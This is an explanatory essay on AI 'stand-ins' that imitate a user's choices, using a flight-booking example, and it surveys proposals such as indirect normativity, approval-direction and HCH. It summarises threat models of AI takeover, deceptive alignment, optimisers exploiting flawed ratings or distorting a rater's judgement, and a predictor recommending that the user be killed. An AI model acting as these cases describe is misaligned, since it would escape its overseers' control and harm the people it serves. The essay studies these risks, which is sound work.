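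Ana's reasons are still useful if we assume that they are often partly true, and the assistant can check them. It could offer her the same connection with a guarantee that covers all her losses if she misses it. The connection saves her €100, so she should accept if she would pay only €20 to avoid the layover itself, and refuse if she would pay €140. If she blames the risk of missing the connection but still refuses the guaranteed one, the risk probably wasn't her main reason.

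### Choices unlike any on record

A real stand-in has a second limit, because its developer has records of only some of Ana's choices. Suppose they show that layovers of one, two and three hours are as bad for her as losing €20, €40 and €60. All of these are matched exactly by the formula

cost = 20*h* + *k*(*h* − 1)(*h* − 2)(*h* − 3)

where *h* is the number of hours and *k* can be any number, because the second part is zero at one, two and three hours. For a nine-hour layover, the cost is €180 if *k* is 0 and €516 if *k* is 1. Two stand-ins with these values of *k* would get the same score on Ana's records and then book different flights.

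This problem is easier than separating wants from mistakes. Setting *k* to 0 is a simple, sensible first guess, and Ana can correct it by answering a question about a nine-hour layover. But choices have many features, and nobody can ask her about every combination.

Sometimes the categories in the records stop making sense in a new situation. In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong calls this breakdown of a model's concepts "model splintering". For example, Ana has always booked "direct" flights, and all of them happened to be nonstop, but airlines also use the word for a flight that lands on the way and keeps the same flight number. Her records don't show whether she minds landing on the way, changing planes or arriving late, because until now the three always came together.

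A wrong generalisation could be much more serious in a powerful system. In a comment on Arbital, Christiano reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk. A program that predicts a person might infer that the person approves of whatever maximises some quantity. That rule could fit every ordinary recorded decision and still lead the program to recommend something terrible, even killing the user, when it has options that no person has ever had.

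#### An imitator that asks when its candidates disagree

A stand-in can reduce this danger by leaving unfamiliar choices to the person. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed an imitator that underestimates the probability of each action and, with the remaining probability, asks the person what to do. One way to underestimate is to use the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns to the action.

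| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour layover: accept | 80% | 75% | 75% |
| Two-hour layover: refuse | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Two-hour layover: ask Ana | – | – | 5% |
| Nine-hour layover: accept | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Nine-hour layover: refuse | 20% | 90% | 20% |
| Nine-hour layover: ask Ana | – | – | 70% |

Cohen and colleagues proved a limit on how likely an imitator can make an event that would be unlikely if the person acted the whole time. The imitator also asks the person less often as it learns. Unlike earlier guarantees, theirs doesn't require a situation that restarts after each attempt, so it can cover actions that can't be undone, such as buying a nonrefundable ticket. But like other methods that rely on disagreement among candidate models, this one would not detect a mistake that every candidate shares.

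### Proposals that use an imitated person as the judge

Some proposals for controlling powerful AI let a predicted person decide what the machine should do. They differ in how much they require of the prediction.

#### Indirect normativity

The 2012 proposal by Christiano builds a model of one person and lets it think. The argument has three premises:

1. The simplest model that fits the person's recorded behaviour would also behave like the person in new situations.

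2. In a favourable environment, with a computer and enough time, that person would work out what is worth wanting.

3. A powerful AI could estimate the person's conclusion without running the whole simulation.

If all three are true, an AI that pursues whatever the simulated person settles on will have a good goal. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical blog post, compares defining a goal this way to defining a number as the count of primes below some gigantic figure, which is precise even though nobody can do the count.

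This avoids part of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The software uses simplicity only to predict what the person would do, and the simulated person then works out what they want. But the second premise is a normative assumption, because it treats the result of long reflection as what the person really wants.

The proposal needs extremely high fidelity, because the model has to stay accurate through what might be centuries of thought in an environment the person has never been in. Even with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a permanent error each day, the simulation would more likely than not go wrong within 200 years.

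In a reply on the forum thread *What is paul-boxing?*, a writer who appears to be Christiano is less worried about small errors, because a slightly faulty simulation of a mind would quickly make bad predictions and observations of the person would soon rule it out. This is a good answer for faults that affect ordinary behaviour, but it doesn't cover a fault that appears only after decades of reflection, because no records of such behaviour exist.

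*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that choices about the model can be moral choices without appearing to be. Its author is less charitable when hungry, so a simulation without hunger might reason better. But hunger also helps people understand suffering, and a mind that has never felt it might care less about others. A comment on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* objects that simulating an entire person also copies their biases and concern for status.

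A small error in the final goal can also have larger effects when a machine pursues that goal hard. Suppose a description of what Ana wants leaves out sleep. The omission hardly matters when the assistant compares three daytime flights, but if it searches 10,000 itineraries for the cheapest, it may well pick one that leaves at 4 a.m.

#### Approval-directed agents

An approval-directed agent takes the action that a person would rate highest on reflection. Rating an action requires much less reflection than judging a whole future. The Arbital page on approval-direction gives the example of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To guide an AI's choice, a person only needs to know which box is more likely to contain the diamond, given what the AI knows. Similarly, Ana can rate a booking without knowing how the trip will turn out.

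The argument for this design also has three premises:

1. The person can understand everything relevant that the AI knows about its options.

2. The AI can predict the person's considered rating of each option.

3. An action that the person approves of on reflection is good enough to take.

Developers can test the second premise because the reflection is short enough to carry out. A person could spend a week studying an option with help from existing AI systems, and developers could then train the agent on that person's rating. The Arbital page calls it a big open question whether this would inform people well enough.

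The ratings also have to reflect how much better one option is than another. Suppose a connection saves Ana €20 after allowing for its discomfort, but carries the same 2% risk of losing €1,500. On average, she would lose €10 by taking it. If she gives 1 to whichever flight turns out better and 0 to the other, the connection has an expected rating of 0.98, and the agent books it.

Small errors in predicted ratings can become large ones, because the agent looks for the highest prediction. Suppose 1,000 itineraries are equally good, and their predicted ratings have independent random errors that are typically about one point on a ten-point scale. The itinerary that looks best will be overrated by about three points on average. An agent that copied Ana's choices would also make errors, but it wouldn't select for them. If the agent shows the options to a real person, it may also find one that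 gets a high rating by distorting the person's judgement.

Another problem is that a stand-in can judge only what the person understands now. Suppose an AI proposes an engineering method that depends on physics nobody has discovered yet. Today's best engineer would not understand it, and neither would a perfect stand-in for them. The engineer might learn the physics over several months, but a stand-in that copies their present answers might not learn as they would. Having people check every judgement would also be impractical if the AI considers millions of plans.

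#### Humans consulting HCH

One response is to give the imitated person help. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* describes a person who can ask questions of a machine that perfectly imitates them. The imitated person has such a machine too, and so on without end. HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH".

If Ana had to plan a year of travel for her company, she could ask one copy to compare the airlines and another to estimate the risk of delays. The second copy could ask other copies about particular airports. None of them would need to understand the whole plan.

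The hope is that a careful person with this kind of help could make much better judgements than they could alone. This requires that people can split hard questions into easier ones and combine the answers without losing something important. A real version would also have to replace the perfect copies with predictions. Arbital describes three versions: one based on a prediction algorithm, one on a program that learns to get high scores from the assisted person, and one on a market. The page does not settle whether any of them would be as capable as the technology it is built on, or would stay faithful to the person's judgement. These two aims partly conflict, because a more cautious person makes the system safer but less useful.

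Errors can spread quickly through such a system. If every question leads to five more, down to three levels, answering the first takes 156 answers in total. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, all 156 are right only 21% of the time. Putting every question to three copies of the stand-in and taking the majority answer would raise this to about 95% if the copies made independent mistakes, but they are likely to make the same mistakes.

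#### Copying the person directly

The simplest design predicts what the user would do and does it. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, from Christiano's blog on AI control, calls this a copycat. A copycat is appealing because it should never do anything the user wouldn't do, which would rule out most catastrophes. If the user isn't good enough at the task, the copycat could imitate a user who has help from another AI.

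Christiano objects that machines can't copy people exactly, and the closest copy may be useless. He imagines a person who stacks blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. Its behaviour matches the person's 5% of the time if it always knocks the blocks over, and never if it always stacks them. By this and several other natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time.

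The same could happen to Ana's assistant. Suppose that when an airline cancels her flight, she phones and gets a new seat 95% of the time, and otherwise gives up. If the assistant can only send emails, which Ana never does, its closest imitation of her is to give up every time. Ana would want it to email the airline.

Arbital concludes that people don't even want a guarantee that the machine will never do anything they wouldn't do. If the machine instead maximises something, such as a rater's score for how well it reproduced the intended behaviour, this brings back the danger that it will exploit errors in the score.

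### Whether imitation is safe

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend imitation against a more extreme worry, that a very advanced imitator could cause human extinction. They write that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept extinction if they had such control. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be imitating humans extremely poorly, and training pushes it to imitate them well.

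They answer six opposing arguments, two from Yudkowsky and one each from Christiano, David Krueger, Branwen, and Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Christiano and Branwen consider theirs possible but not likely.

| Argument | How an imitator could become dangerous | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Attention director | A part that decides what to think about seizes resources to improve its predictions | The part's actions have only ever affected a calculation, so it would not expect them to affect the outside world |
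| Cartesian demon | The imitator suspects that distant beings produced its data, and repeats harmful "mistakes" they planted | Simpler theories explain the same data without those beings |
| Simplicity of optimality | Acting optimally is a simpler idea than acting as a person would, so the imitator learns that instead | An advanced imitator could easily tell human actions from optimal ones |
| Character destiny | The imitator treats its text as a story about an AI takeover and continues it | A human author can describe a takeover but can't write a plan that works |
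| Rational subroutine | Simulating human planning requires an ability to plan, which then pursues its own ends | A planning routine only outputs a plan, and nothing carries it out |
| Deceptive alignment | A hidden planner imitates well during training and acts on its own goals afterwards | The planner doesn't improve the imitation, so training would tend to wear it away |

The third argument is the most relevant to personal stand-ins. Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that a flexible model trained to copy human decisions should learn something like the planning behind them. Cohen and Hutter reply that it would learn to plan as people do, often a little lazily, and that no person has ever planned by first taking over the world. The evidence from current stand-ins is mixed. Park and colleagues found that theirs chose more rationally than the people they imitated,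 even when given rich personal material, so imitators can err towards optimal choices, though doing so in a money game is very different from seizing power.

Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their answer to the deceptive alignment argument isn't conclusive, since part of it depends on how developers build future models. Their basic argument also assumes that the imitation is good. The discussion thread *Just Imitate Humans?* raises two doubts about relying on imitation. An imitation may differ from the person in ways that matter for safety, and people may not be safe in extreme circumstances. Even a perfect copy of a decent person might behave badly after gaining powers no person has ever had.

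The argument applies only to programs trained to imitate. Cohen and Hutter consider programs trained to achieve long-term goals as competently as possible to be much more dangerous. Many simulated users fall between the two, because they run on chat models that developers have also trained to get high ratings.

### Which self to imitate

Ana changes over time, so even a perfect imitation has to be of her at a particular moment and in a particular state of mind.

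The present Ana chooses with the knowledge and mood she has when the assistant asks. This version is the easiest to test, because researchers can compare the stand-in's answers with hers. It also keeps her mistakes, including any misjudgement of a 2% risk.

The reflective Ana has better information or has thought for longer. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice from the fridge. There is none, so you bring lemonade, because you expect your friend would want it if they knew what you know. The page also covers what people would want if they understood themselves better or had more self-control.

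Giving the stand-in a new fact is easier to defend than giving it more self-control. If Ana learns the real odds of missing her flight and accepts the connection, she can see why her choice changed. An Ana with more self-control might take every cheap connection and save for a flat, but the present Ana may regard that as someone else's idea of a good life. Short reflection is also easier to check than long reflection. Researchers could give people the relevant facts and a week to think, then compare their choices with the stand-in's predictions, but they can't check what anyone would conclude after 200 years.

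The future Ana may have a child, a bad back or a higher salary. The assistant has reason to consider her when it buys something that lasts, such as a five-year rail pass. But researchers can test a prediction about her only by waiting, and the assistant's own decisions help determine who she becomes. She might stop minding connections if the assistant books them for five years, but find them unbearable if it books direct flights instead. Each future Ana might approve of the bookings that produced her, so asking a stand-in for either one wouldn't show which flights to book now.
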